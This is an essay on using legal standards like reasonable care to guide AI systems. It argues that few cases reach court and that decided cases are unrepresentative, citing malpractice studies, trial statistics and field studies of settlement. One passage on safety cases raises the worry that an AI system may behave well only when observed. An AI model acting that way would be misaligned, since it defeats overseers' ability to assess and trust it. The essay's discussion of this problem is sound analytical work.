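# Rare and unrepresentative court cases as a limit on legal standards for AI

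## What a legal standard is and why it has been proposed for AI

A legal standard is a norm stated in general terms, such as the duty to take reasonable care, which courts apply to particular conduct after the event. Lawmakers fix the content of a legal rule, such as a speed limit, in advance. Most areas of law use both. A group of legal scholars and computer scientists has recently proposed designing AI systems to follow the law that governs people, including its standards. A system that gives medical advice or spends a user's money would then have to take the care that the law expects from a person doing the same work.

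Legal standards are attractive for AI partly because courts have worked on the meaning of care for well over a century. But courts do this by deciding disputes, and very little human conduct leads to a dispute that a court decides. How much this matters depends on how much of a standard's content comes from decided cases.

### Reasonable care on the road

California's law on speed contains both a standard and a rule. The standard, in *Section 22350* of the California Vehicle Code (2024), forbids driving faster "than is reasonable or prudent" given the weather, the visibility, the traffic and the road. The rule is a maximum of 65 miles per hour on most of the state's highways, according to the LA County Department of Public Works' *Speed Limits*. A driver can use the speedometer to stay under the maximum, but other people decide later whether 50 miles per hour was prudent in fog at dusk, using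 evidence about the fog and the traffic. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2012) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers supply the detail of a rule when they issue it, and an adjudicator supplies the detail of a standard after somebody has acted.

Adjudication is a court's decision on who is right. Suppose that the driver in the fog hits a cyclist, who sues. If the case goes to trial, a jury or judge decides whether the driver took reasonable care, which is a ruling on the merits. The judge may instead dismiss the claim because the cyclist filed it too late, without deciding whether the driver took reasonable care. Or the driver's insurer may pay the cyclist to drop the claim. This is a settlement, an agreement that ends the dispute without a court deciding it. If the case is tried and then appealed, the appeal judges may publish an opinion on what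 drivers owe to cyclists in fog. That opinion is a precedent, which later courts must either follow or distinguish by showing that the facts before them differ. A jury's verdict does not set a precedent. Jurors give no reasons, and another jury may reach a different verdict on the same facts.

The driver's duty comes partly from statutes as well as from precedent. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), a model jury instruction, jurors must find a driver negligent if the driver broke a safety law without an excuse and the breach was a substantial factor in the harm. The law must also be meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. Keeping to the speed limit does not prove care, however, and a driver who does 60 in thick fog can still be found negligent. Some of California's speed limits combine a rule with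 a standard. Under *Vehicle Code section 22351*, a driver who exceeds a "prima facie" limit has broken the law unless the driver proves that the speed was safe in the conditions at the time.

Model instructions also put the general duty into plainer words. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) breaks a driver's reasonable care down into keeping a lookout and controlling the speed and movement of the vehicle. The Council cites ten decisions in support, dating from 1919 to 1975. In one, from 1934, the court held that glare from the sun or headlights does not relieve a driver of the duty to expect other people on the road, and in another, from 1959, that care can require swerving as well as braking. Ten decisions are very few compared with the amount of driving in California since 1919, but the Council still relies on them, presumably because the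 basic task of driving has changed little. A small number of cases therefore does not by itself show that a standard lacks content.

The Judicial Council of California notes in *CACI No. 400. Negligence* that in most cases courts have set no standard more precise than the conduct of a reasonably prudent person in like circumstances, because what is ordinary care in one situation may be negligence in another.

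Custom settles some of what a legal standard leaves open. In the leading American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs each lost a barge and its cargo of coal in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither master heard the evening forecast that would have sent a prudent master into shelter. The owner's defence was that most tug companies did not provide receivers. The federal appeals judge Learned Hand (1932) accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but ruled that custom could not be the final test, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. "Courts must in the end say what is required," Hand wrote. Custom can also become a rule. California's traffic engineers base many posted limits on the speed that 85 percent of drivers stay at or below. The LA County Department of Public Works explains that this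 practice assumes most motorists drive reasonably.

Judges sometimes try to turn a standard into a rule based on one case, and the results can be poor. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that a driver who could not see along the tracks at a level crossing might have to stop, get out and look. The Court faced the same question seven years later, after a train struck the car of a driver named Pokora at a crossing with a blocked view. The trial judge had ruled for the railway because Pokora had stayed in the car. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a train can cover a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so it may arrive just as the driver gets back behind the wheel (*Summary of Pokora v. Wabash Ry. Co., S. Ct U.S. 1934*, 2017). The justices warned against framing rules of conduct without a background of experience to draw on. They rejected the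 rigid duty and left the jury to decide whether the driver had acted reasonably (LSD.Law, *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co*). The warning applies with some force to AI agents because their conduct is so new.

### When a rule is worth its cost

Whether lawmakers should prefer a rule or a standard depends heavily on how often the conduct occurs. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual form of this argument. A rule takes more work to make, because somebody has to investigate the conduct and settle the details before anyone acts. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to estimate what it requires and courts have to work out its content. Lawmakers make the law once, but the work of using it recurs with every act. A rule is therefore preferable when the conduct is frequent and uniform, and a standard when it is rare or varied.

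In an invented example, a rule costs $1,000,000 to draw up and a standard costs $100,000. For each act, a person spends $1 looking up the rule or $10 estimating what the standard requires. One act in a thousand reaches a court, which spends $2,000 applying the rule or $5,000 applying the standard. Each act then costs $3 on average under the rule ($1 plus a thousandth of $2,000) and $15 under the standard.

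| Number of acts | Total cost with a rule | Total cost with a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.03 million | $0.25 million |
| 75,000 | $1.225 million | $1.225 million |
| 1,000,000 | $4 million | $15.1 million |

The rule breaks even at 75,000 acts, which is the extra cost of making it ($900,000) divided by the saving per act ($12). Variety among the acts favors the standard. If the million acts fall into a thousand different situations and each needs its own million-dollar rule, the rules cost about $1 billion, while the single standard still costs $15.1 million. This is why the law sets a numerical speed limit for open highways but only a general duty of care for the many different ways a driver can be careless.

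An AI agent changes the figures, but the trade-off remains. Suppose an agent spends one cent estimating what a standard requires or a tenth of a cent looking up a rule, and no court ever becomes involved. The saving per act shrinks to $0.009, and the break-even point rises to 100 million acts. An agent that performs the same kind of act a billion times still far exceeds that, so on Kaplow's reasoning a rule is worth writing. But a general-purpose agent performs many kinds of act. If it spreads a billion acts evenly over a million kinds, it performs each kind a thousand times, and a rule for any one kind would save only $9. AI may also make rules cheaper to draft, but much of what such agents do still looks like the varied conduct for which lawmakers have always relied on standards.

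The calculation also assumes that the standard has an answer for the agent to estimate. For human conduct, precedent partly provides that answer. Once an appeal court has decided what care requires in fog, the decision works much like a rule for everyone who later drives in fog, and the question has to be worked out only once. Precedent can do this only where a court has decided a case of the relevant kind.

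### Legal alignment

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the proposal to use law in this way. It defines legal alignment as the field that studies how to design AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Legal alignment uses law to shape the behaviour of the system itself, which distinguishes it from regulating AI companies or suing them.

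Proposals for using law to guide AI can be divided into three pathways. The first uses the content of law as a target. A coding agent that builds a website would respect copyright, and a diagnostic system would meet the legal standard of care. Each would follow the law that applies to a human doing the same work, whether or not that law binds the AI system. The second pathway uses the methods of legal interpretation. A system instructed to "respect privacy" could reason from similar past cases and from the purpose of the instruction, as a judge does with a vague statute. The third uses legal structures. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, could be a model for an assistant that handles a user's money. The assistant would stay within the authority it has been given and ask when the instructions are unclear. The standard of reasonable care belongs mainly to the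 first pathway.

The main argument for using a legal standard is legitimacy. Developers largely decide how their systems should behave, in documents they write themselves, called constitutions or model specifications. Laws in a democracy ideally come from public and accountable procedures, and judges have to give reasons for their decisions. Kolt and colleagues add that law is more concrete than most company documents, since courts test it in real disputes and it becomes more complete as precedent accumulates.

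Both arguments depend on adjudication more than they may seem to. If a developer writes "take reasonable care" into a specification and then pays contractors to label which actions are careful, the developer is supplying the content of a standard whose wording comes from the law. A standard's legitimacy carries over to AI only to the extent that legislatures, courts and juries have given it content, or that somebody with comparable authority does so now.

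Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, necessary but insufficient for safe and ethical AI, because the law doesn't address many important questions. They also accept that strict compliance can be unjust, that concepts such as intent fit AI systems badly, and that lawmakers did not design existing law for the small decisions of billions of AI agents. But a lower bound is useful only to someone who can tell where it lies, which for a legal standard means knowing roughly which conduct a court would condemn.

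### Three jobs for a standard

How precisely anyone needs to know this depends on what the standard is used for, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish between its uses.

A legal standard can guide training. Developers can include statutes, judicial opinions and worked examples in a model's training material, or base the model's specification on legal principles. Some researchers collect repositories of past decisions for a similar purpose. Training requires many examples, and these should include ordinary, acceptable conduct, because a model that learned about driving only from crashes would misunderstand ordinary driving. However, training can tolerate some doubt about borderline cases.

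A standard can also be used to judge single acts. Kolt and colleagues suggest filters that check whether a proposed action would break the law, and tests of whether systems comply with the law as they carry out tasks. Such judgments depend mainly on the decision threshold, the point on a scale of conduct at which a court would switch from finding for the defendant to finding for the plaintiff. A rough idea of where the threshold lies is enough to judge an act far from it, but judging an act close to it requires knowing its position precisely.

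The most demanding use of a legal standard is as the specification against which people check a system's goals or dispositions, meaning its tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has an adequate level of legal alignment. Such an argument has to cover situations that have not arisen yet. Negligence law offers limited help because it concerns conduct. The decisions that the Judicial Council of California cites hold minors and people with mental disabilities to the ordinary adult standard of driving, whatever their individual capacities. Likewise, thirty years of careful driving do not excuse a driver who once fails to look. Courts assess what the driver did on the occasion in question, so a driver who slows down only when a police car is in view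 has taken reasonable care on those occasions. People who assess AI systems worry that a system may likewise behave well only when it is observed. Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility of systems that accept law as a guide to action instead of merely avoiding sanctions, but two systems could differ in that respect and still have identical records in court.

### Two claims about decided cases

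The doubt about using legal standards for AI rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that courts decide too few cases to give a standard the content it needs for use in AI. The second is that decided cases are unrepresentative, because some kinds of dispute are much more likely than others to reach a decision. The resulting difference between decided cases and all disputes is called a selection effect.

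Cases can be rare without being unrepresentative, and vice versa. If a court ruled on 1,000 acts drawn at random from a billion, it could estimate the violation rate (the share of all acts that breach the standard) to within about three percentage points in 95% of such samples, even though it had decided only one act in a million. If it instead ruled on a million acts that had all ended in a crash, it would have a thousand times as many decisions but a much worse basis for estimating how often people drive carelessly.

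The ten California decisions on drivers count against the simple claim that court decisions are too rare to define a legal standard. So do the statutes and customs that give reasonable care much of its content without a trial. A critic would have to show both that courts rule on little conduct and that nothing else defines the standard. A critic who objects that the cases are unrepresentative would also have to show more than a difference between decided and undecided disputes, because a skewed set of cases can be badly misleading about the violation rate and still show fairly well where the decision threshold lies.

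## How little conduct reaches a judgment: counts of injuries, claims, settlements and trials

Before a court can decide whether somebody took reasonable care, someone has to notice a harm, blame another person or organisation for it and ask for a remedy. If that fails, they have to sue and keep the case going until a judge or jury rules on the merits. Researchers have counted how many potential cases drop out at most of these stages. The most informative counts come from American hospitals, whose records describe what happened to patients whether or not anyone complained.

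### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat gave the stages leading to a dispute their usual names in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981). Naming is recognising that an experience was harmful. Blaming is holding another person or organisation at fault, which turns the harm into a grievance. Claiming is telling them about the grievance and asking for a remedy. A claim becomes a dispute when the other side rejects all or part of it.

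Felstiner and colleagues gave the example of shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. The workers had no dispute until they came to see the trouble as a disease, a step called naming, and held their employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible. The researchers argued that most potential disputes disappear at these early stages, and that naming may matter more than any later decision. Naming is also hard to study, because asking people about their symptoms can make them notice an illness.

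Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, measured what happens once people have a grievance. In January 1980 interviewers telephoned about 1,000 households in each of five federal court districts and asked about 33 kinds of problem over the previous three years. Miller and Sarat concentrated on grievances worth at least $1,000 (roughly $4,000 at today's prices), which about 40% of households had. The table shows how many of every 1,000 such grievances reached each later stage. Scholars call this pattern the dispute pyramid. Torts are wrongs, such as negligence, for which the victim can sue.

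| Stage | All grievances | Torts | Discrimination | Problems after divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claim | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Dispute | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Use of a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filing | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Only 50 grievances in 1,000 led to a court filing, and the rate varied widely with the subject. Most people with a tort grievance made a claim, and the other side usually came to terms without a dispute. Miller and Sarat attribute this to insurers' routine handling of such claims. Seven in ten people who believed they had suffered discrimination never made a claim. Divorced people went to court far more often, partly because changes to alimony or visiting arrangements often require it, and much of the courts' work for them was administrative. The pattern doesn't seem to be limited to the United States.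 Indisputably's *Kritzer on Complaining & Claiming*, a blog summary of later research, reports that the political scientist Herbert Kritzer found that similar problems lead to claims, lawyers and lawsuits at similar rates in different countries.

A survey of grievances cannot count injuries that the victims never noticed, as Fitzgerald and Dickins pointed out in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* (1981). Miller and Sarat also could not check which grievances a court would have upheld. Their counts show what people do once they blame somebody. To find out how often careless conduct leads to a claim, researchers have to identify the conduct first and then count the claims that follow.

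### Negligent injuries that lead to no claim

Researchers in the Harvard Medical Practice Study drew a random sample of 31,429 patients who had stayed in New York hospitals in 1984. Reviewers read the medical records, looked for injuries caused by treatment, and judged which resulted from negligence. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, then matched the patients with statewide data on malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight (2.9%) had made a claim. After correcting for differences between the sample and the state, the researchers estimated the rate at 1.53%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%.

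Localio and colleagues also estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims statewide, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. Fewer than one in 7.6 negligent injuries led to a claim, however, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose injuries, if they had any, did not meet the study's definition of negligence.

New York has many lawyers, and malpractice claims were surging there in the mid-1980s, so the result might not have held elsewhere. Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, therefore repeated the study in two states where patients made about half as many claims per doctor. Nurses screened 14,700 hospital records from 1992, and physicians reviewed the ones that raised concern. The physicians counted an injury as negligent if they thought the treating doctor had more likely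 than not fallen below the standard expected in the local practice community. They found 587 injuries from treatment, 161 of them negligent. About 97% of the negligently injured patients made no claim. Even when the injury caused significant or major disability, the estimated chance of a claim was 3.8%.

These rates are far below those in the 1980 survey, in which people made a claim over 857 of every 1,000 tort grievances. The two kinds of study cover different problems, and a car crash is more obvious to its victim than a surgeon's mistake. But we would expect such a gap if most negligently injured patients never learn that their treatment went wrong, or never blame the doctor for it. The largest drop in potential cases would then come before anyone has a grievance, as Felstiner and colleagues supposed. Users who don't check an AI agent's work could easily miss its mistakes in the same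 way.

### Claims without negligence

In the Utah and Colorado sample, 18 patients had made a claim. The reviewers found negligence in four of those cases and no injury from treatment in ten.

| Patients in Utah and Colorado | Number | Number who claimed | Share who claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a negligent injury | 161 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Without a negligent injury | 14,539 | 14 | 0.1% |

Negligently injured patients were about 26 times as likely to claim as everyone else, so the table does not support the conclusion critics of malpractice law have drawn from results like these, that patients sue more or less at random. These patients were still a minority of claimants because there were 90 times as many patients without a negligent injury. Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, compared this to screening for a rare disease, where even a fairly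 accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

The share of claims without negligence is also much less certain than the share of negligent injuries without a claim. Fourteen out of 18 is 78%, but with so few claims the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 92%. In New York the reviewers found negligence in 8 of the 47 claims they analysed, or 17%. *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* (2005) argues that the study was neither large enough nor designed to test whether claims are valid. Hospital records may not show, for example, that a clinic negligently missed a patient's cancer months earlier. Physicians who reviewed the same records disagreed about negligence in more than a quarter of the cases where the question arose. If 17 doubtful cases in New York were negligent, the share of claims with negligence would rise from 17% to about 50%.

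A larger review suggests that the share of claims involving a medical error may be higher still. Studdert and other researchers (2006) asked physicians to examine 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. About 40% of the claims were groundless, according to Claims Journal's *Study: Four Out of 10 Medical Malpractice Cases are Groundless* (2006), and the great majority of those ended with no payment. On that estimate, most claims do concern a medical error, but this does not change the finding that few negligent injuries lead to a claim.

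All of these figures depend on the reviewing doctors' opinions of what proper care required, because no court had ruled on most of the conduct. In effect, the doctors applied a legal standard to a random sample of conduct, which courts never do.

### From lawsuit to trial

In the hospital studies, a claim was any demand for compensation, and some claimants never sued. Those who do sue are unlikely to reach trial. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*, federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial. Only 115 of the 162,125 personal injury cases in one category, presumably in large part mass litigation over a few products, reached trial. Without that category, the rate is about 0.6%.

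In the year to June 1990, 9,263 federal civil cases reached trial, or 4.3% of those closed, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The courts now close nearly twice as many cases as they did then but try less than a fifth as many.

State courts handle the great majority of American civil cases. In the states and territories that reported usable figures for 2024, juries resolved between 0 and 0.28% of civil cases and between 0 and 2.3% of tort cases. The Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group, compiled these rates from National Center for State Courts data in *How Low Can They Go?* Half of all state civil cases concern contracts, mainly debts, tenancies and mortgages, and these cases rarely involve a jury. Juries resolve a larger share of medical malpractice cases, including 4.37% in New York and 4.32% in Utah.

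Judges also try cases without a jury. In Oregon, judges tried 0.67% of the 59,909 civil cases in 2024 and juries tried 0.22%, according to the Oregon Judicial Department's *State Trial Courts Cases Tried Analysis*, so less than 1% were tried at all.

Not all of the other 99% settle. A judge may dismiss a case on procedural grounds or because the law offers no remedy for the complaint. A judge may also grant summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Some plaintiffs give up. Others win by default because the defendant never responds, which is common in debt cases, and the court does not look closely at what the defendant did.

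Court statistics often do not count settlements separately, so researchers have to look for them in individual case records. The legal scholars Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers did this for two US federal districts in *What Is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (2009) and found a settlement rate of about two thirds. Yun-chien Chang and Daniel Klerman, in *Settlement Around the World* (2022), reported much lower rates in several other countries, so American figures are a poor guide to settlement rates elsewhere.

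The trial rate understates how often judges rule on conduct, because summary judgment can be a ruling on the merits. But if two thirds of federal cases settle, no more than a third can end in a merits ruling. The real share must be well below that, since the remaining third also includes abandoned cases and procedural dismissals.

### From verdict to precedent

Juries heard 1,182 of the 1,681 federal trials, and their verdicts, which come without reasons, set no precedent. Jurors may have to answer separately on a verdict form whether a doctor was negligent and whether the negligence caused the patient's injury, but other doctors cannot learn from a "yes" to the first question what this one should have done. A federal judge who tries a case without a jury must explain the decision, but other courts do not have to follow it.

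Binding precedent comes from appeal courts, and the losing side appeals only some judgments. Many appeals concern procedure. In others, the judges ask only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict. After such an appeal, doctors or drivers know that a jury may condemn the conduct, but not whether another jury could reasonably excuse it.

Appeal courts also choose not to set precedent in many of their decisions. The federal courts of appeals label most of their opinions "unpublished". Anyone can usually read these opinions, and lawyers may cite any issued since 2007, but later panels of judges need not follow them. California goes further and, with few exceptions, forbids lawyers to cite its appeal courts' unpublished opinions.

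Judges generally publish only opinions that change or clarify the law, so each unpublished opinion may add little to legal doctrine. But an opinion that applies a familiar standard to new facts can still help locate the decision threshold. AI developers can use such opinions as worked examples for training whether or not they bind a court. This gives developers more reasoned decisions than precedent alone would provide, though these decisions still cover only conduct that led to a lawsuit.

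### The stages combined: medical negligence in New York

New York has figures on medical negligence for nearly every stage from injury to trial. Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991), in *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients*, used the Harvard study's sample to estimate how many patients were injured across the state. The table multiplies their estimate by the sample's claim rate and then by New York's recent jury trial rate.

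| Stage | Number | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged from hospital | 2,671,863 | State total, 1984 |
| Injuries from treatment | 98,609 | Estimate from the record review, 1984 |
| Negligent injuries | 27,179 | Estimate from the record review, 1984 |
| Claims by negligently injured patients | About 416 | 1.53% claim rate in the sample, 1984 |
| Jury trials over those injuries | About 18 | 4.37% jury trial rate in malpractice cases, 2024 |

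On these figures, a jury would judge about one in 1,500 negligent injuries. Combining the 2.5% claim rate for Utah and Colorado in 1992 with Utah's 2024 jury trial rate gives about one in 900.

The last row of the table combines populations 40 years apart. The claims from 1984 include demands that never became lawsuits, while the trial rate covers only cases that reached a court. That rate also includes lawsuits with no negligence behind them and leaves out trials before a judge alone. Trials were probably also more common in the 1980s. Even with these differences, juries probably judged very few of the negligent injuries. If they had tried one in five of the 416 claims, they would have judged only about 83 of the 27,179 negligent injuries, or three in 1,000. The table also leaves out careless treatment that injured nobody, so juries must have judged an even smaller share of all careless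 treatment.

None of these studies followed cases through to a published opinion, so we can only guess how many of the 18 trials would produce a precedent. If one in ten did, a year of hospital treatment for more than 2.5 million patients would yield about two precedents.

Counts like these show that rulings are rare, but not whether the 18 trials are typical of the 27,179 injuries. Changes in the counts also don't show whether people are behaving more carefully. State courts in the 75 largest US counties held 47% fewer civil trials in 2001 than in 1992. Eisenberg cited this fall in a 2008 paper for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, *The Need for a National Civil Justice Survey of Incidence and Claiming Behavior*, and argued that nobody can interpret such trends properly without knowing the number of underlying injuries and other incidents, which no agency systematically counts.

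To detect bias, researchers have to compare the cases that drop out with those that continue. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, conclude from a large body of this research that disputes reaching trial are not a random sample of all disputes. The hospital records show that selection begins much earlier. Studdert and colleagues compared 109 negligently injured patients in Colorado who made no claim with 256 patients who claimed over treatment in the same year. Those who made no claim had seven times the odds of being 75 or older and more than three times the odds of being on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They also had six times the odds of having suffered only a minor disability. Courts therefore hear relatively little about careless treatment of old and poor patients, or about mistakes that do minor damage.

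## How settlement and custom apply a standard outside court: field studies

Courts rule on so little conduct that a standard such as reasonable care must affect behavior mostly outside court, if at all. The usual explanation is that people anticipate what a court would do. A driver slows down in fog partly to avoid losing a lawsuit, and an insurer pays an injured cyclist roughly what it expects a jury to award. Lawyers call this influence the shadow of the law. If it extends far enough, a few decided cases could govern a great deal of conduct that never reaches court. Researchers have tested this by interviewing people who handle disputes without judges, including insurance adjusters, manufacturers and cattle ranchers.

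### Bargaining over an expected judgment

The phrase "bargaining in the shadow of the law" comes from the title of a study of divorce by Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979). Most divorcing couples agree on how to divide their property and their time with the children, and judges usually approve the agreement with little scrutiny. Mnookin and Kornhauser argued that the law still matters to these couples, because what each spouse could get at trial determines what each can demand in negotiation. In *Divorce Bargaining*, Mnookin (1985) wrote that the legal system mainly affects the couples who bargain, since they far outnumber those who go to trial.

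In the simplest example, a childless couple own $10,000 of stock. A trial would cost each spouse $1,000, and the judge is certain to divide the stock equally, so each would end up with $4,000. Any settlement that gives each spouse between $4,000 and $6,000 is therefore at least as good for both as a trial. The range stays the same if the judge will instead give all the stock to one spouse, provided each has an even chance of getting it and neither minds the risk. A spouse who dislikes risk would accept less than $4,000 to avoid the gamble, and the other spouse can exploit that.

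Negligence claims fit the same model. Suppose the cyclist hit in the fog has losses of $100,000, a trial would cost each side $15,000, and both sides put the chance of a negligence verdict at 60%. The cyclist can expect to net $45,000 from a trial ($60,000 less $15,000 in costs) and should accept any offer above that. The driver's insurer can expect to pay $75,000 ($60,000 plus $15,000 in costs) and should offer up to that amount. In general, if *p* is the chance of a negligence verdict, *D* the losses and *c* each side's costs, the settlement range runs from *pD* − *c* to *pD* + *c*.

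| Chance of a negligence verdict | Cyclist's losses | Least the cyclist should accept | Most the insurer should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $100,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| 30% | $100,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| 100% | $60,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |

If an appeal court excuses similar driving in another case and this cyclist's chance of winning falls from 60% to 30%, the claim loses $30,000 of its value even though no judge has looked at it. This effect is known as the shadow of the law. But outsiders can learn little from the settlement amount about how careful the driver was. An insurer might pay $60,000 because the driver was clearly careless and the losses were modest, or because the carelessness was doubtful and the losses were large. The parties use existing case law to settle, but outsiders therefore can't tell from the settlement where the decision threshold lies.

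Mnookin and Kornhauser wrote that no existing theory of bargaining could confidently predict how a change in the law would alter what couples agree to. They left aside the law's influence on earlier decisions, such as whether to marry or have children, because it seemed more speculative. For AI, the influence on earlier decisions matters more. A standard can determine what people pay after a crash without changing how anyone drives. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a study based on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced people, treats even the extent of the law's influence on bargaining as an open question.

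Vague standards make it harder for people to settle disputes by predicting what a court would do. Judges usually decided custody disputes by the child's best interests, and Mnookin and Kornhauser argued that this vague standard put the parent less willing to take risks at a disadvantage. It also made lawyers more necessary, since a parent might need one just to learn how strong a claim was. Reasonable care is similarly vague, so a settlement over it partly reflects which side can better afford to lose. An insurer with thousands of claims can afford a loss far more easily than an injured cyclist can.

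### Negligence as adjusters apply it

For *Settled Out of Court* (1970), the sociologist H. Laurence Ross interviewed 67 adjusters, the insurance employees who investigate car accidents, negotiate with the injured and settle most claims. He also analysed claims files closed in 1962. The adjusters mostly asked which driver had broken a traffic rule, or how the cars had collided, rather than what a reasonable person would have done. They generally blamed a driver who ran into the car in front, or who turned left across oncoming traffic. The position of two cars is much easier to establish than what a careful driver would have noticed, and adjusters were under pressure to close files.

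This pressure also affected payments. The legal scholar Marc Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, cited evidence that insurers overpaid small claims because contesting them cost more than settling, and underpaid large ones because badly injured people could not easily bear the delay and risk of a trial. Ross, in *Insurance Claims Complaints*, concluded more broadly that junior employees such as patrol officers, tax auditors and adjusters usually determine people's legal rights in practice, and that the results differ systematically from what the formal law would predict.

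Ross's statistics came from the files of one insurer, called Acme in the book. In a 1980 update, Ross cited a federal study of 16 insurers, which also found that claims were settled out of court, although a third of paid claimants had filed a lawsuit. Both studies are old and concern American car accidents, which may suit working rules unusually well. Simple rules also do not prevent bias. *Personal Bias in Automobile Claims Settlement*, which used a 1997 survey of closed claims, found that, after controlling for actual fault, adjusters assigned more fault to female, young and elderly drivers than to others. When such claims settle, no judge reviews the adjuster's reasoning.

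Adjusters thus applied a version of negligence to far more accidents than courts could have decided. They did this by turning much of the standard into rules, an approach Kaplow's argument about frequent and uniform conduct would support. But they could rely on a detailed traffic code and a vast number of similar collisions.

### Customs that replace the law

Adjusters at least started from the law of negligence, but many of the businessmen interviewed for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay 1963) paid contract law little attention. Stewart Macaulay, a law professor, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Under the law of the time, a buyer who ordered 1,000 widgets and then cancelled owed the seller its expenses and lost profit. All ten purchasing agents he asked about this expected to be able to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses,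 such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff who discussed it said they often had to accept cancellations. One lawyer's clients objected to the word "breach" because they saw nothing wrong in cancelling.

Often the two sides had no binding contract, or had never agreed on its terms. Buyers and sellers exchanged printed forms with conflicting conditions on the back, which hardly anyone read. A packaging manufacturer checked a sample of its orders from the 1950s and found one of these problems in 60% to 75% of them, depending on the year.

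The companies had other ways to protect themselves. Most products were standardised, or came with specifications that the buyer could test them against. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, and a supplier that let customers down lost orders and was gossiped about. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers whom Macaulay asked had been involved in a contract dispute that went through trial.

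The law still had some influence. Macaulay found that a company's legal position could affect a negotiation even when nobody mentioned it, and that companies planned more carefully when a failure could be very costly. Companies also went to court when a relationship was over. Disputes over a manufacturer ending a dealer's franchise were perhaps the most common business contract cases in the appeal courts. Judges who learned about business from such cases would have seen mainly broken relationships. Macaulay called the findings tentative and warned of sampling bias, since nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin and many made machinery.

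Cattle ranchers in northern California departed from the law more openly. In Shasta County, the owner of stray cattle had to pay for damage they did in "closed range", even if nobody had been careless, but generally owed nothing for damage on unfenced land in "open range", which covered most of the rural county. For *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) investigated whether this difference mattered by conducting 73 interviews, 28 of them with landowners, and checking the accounts against court records and aerial photographs.

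Robert Ellickson found that the landowners followed the same norm almost everywhere: people were responsible for their own animals. Someone who found a stray cow would telephone the owner, who was expected to fetch it promptly and apologise. Neighbours put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. They could wait for debts to even out because they also shared water supplies, repaired fences together and staffed the same volunteer fire department. Ranchers sometimes fed a neighbour's stray for months, at a cost of $10 to $100, and even those who knew they could legally claim the money almost never did. Ellickson concluded that these people resolved their disputes "beyond that shadow", meaning beyond the law's influence on private bargaining.

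Nobody in the study knew all the relevant law. Of 25 landowners, 21 knew whether they lived in open or closed range, but they greatly simplified the rules that applied there. In some respects the judges, lawyers and insurance adjusters knew less. They wrongly assumed that an owner in closed range was liable only for negligence, and they had almost no idea where the closed range was. Ellickson attributed this to how rarely such disputes reached them.

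Ellickson did not interview a representative sample. He sought out people who had owned cattle, suffered damage or campaigned over the law, and they were probably older and wealthier than their neighbours. The sums were also small, and people with more at stake may take more interest in the law. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's later book, points out that the book itself accepts that law has some influence on informal norms. The historian Peter Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, objected that Ellickson explained the ranchers' behaviour with a flawed model of rational economic actors. His objection is more to the explanation than to the interviews, which still show that people can settle disputes peacefully for years while misunderstanding the law. A lack of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that people are following a legal standard.

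### Who chooses the precedents

Where people do bargain in the shadow of the law, their bargains depend on which cases courts have decided, and the parties have some control over that. Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", such as accident victims and divorcing spouses, who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurers, who go often. A one-shotter cares mainly about the result of the case at hand, while a repeat player also cares about the precedent because it will face similar cases later. It can settle cases likely to set a bad precedent for it and fight those likely to set a good one. Over time, the published decisions should come to favour repeat players.

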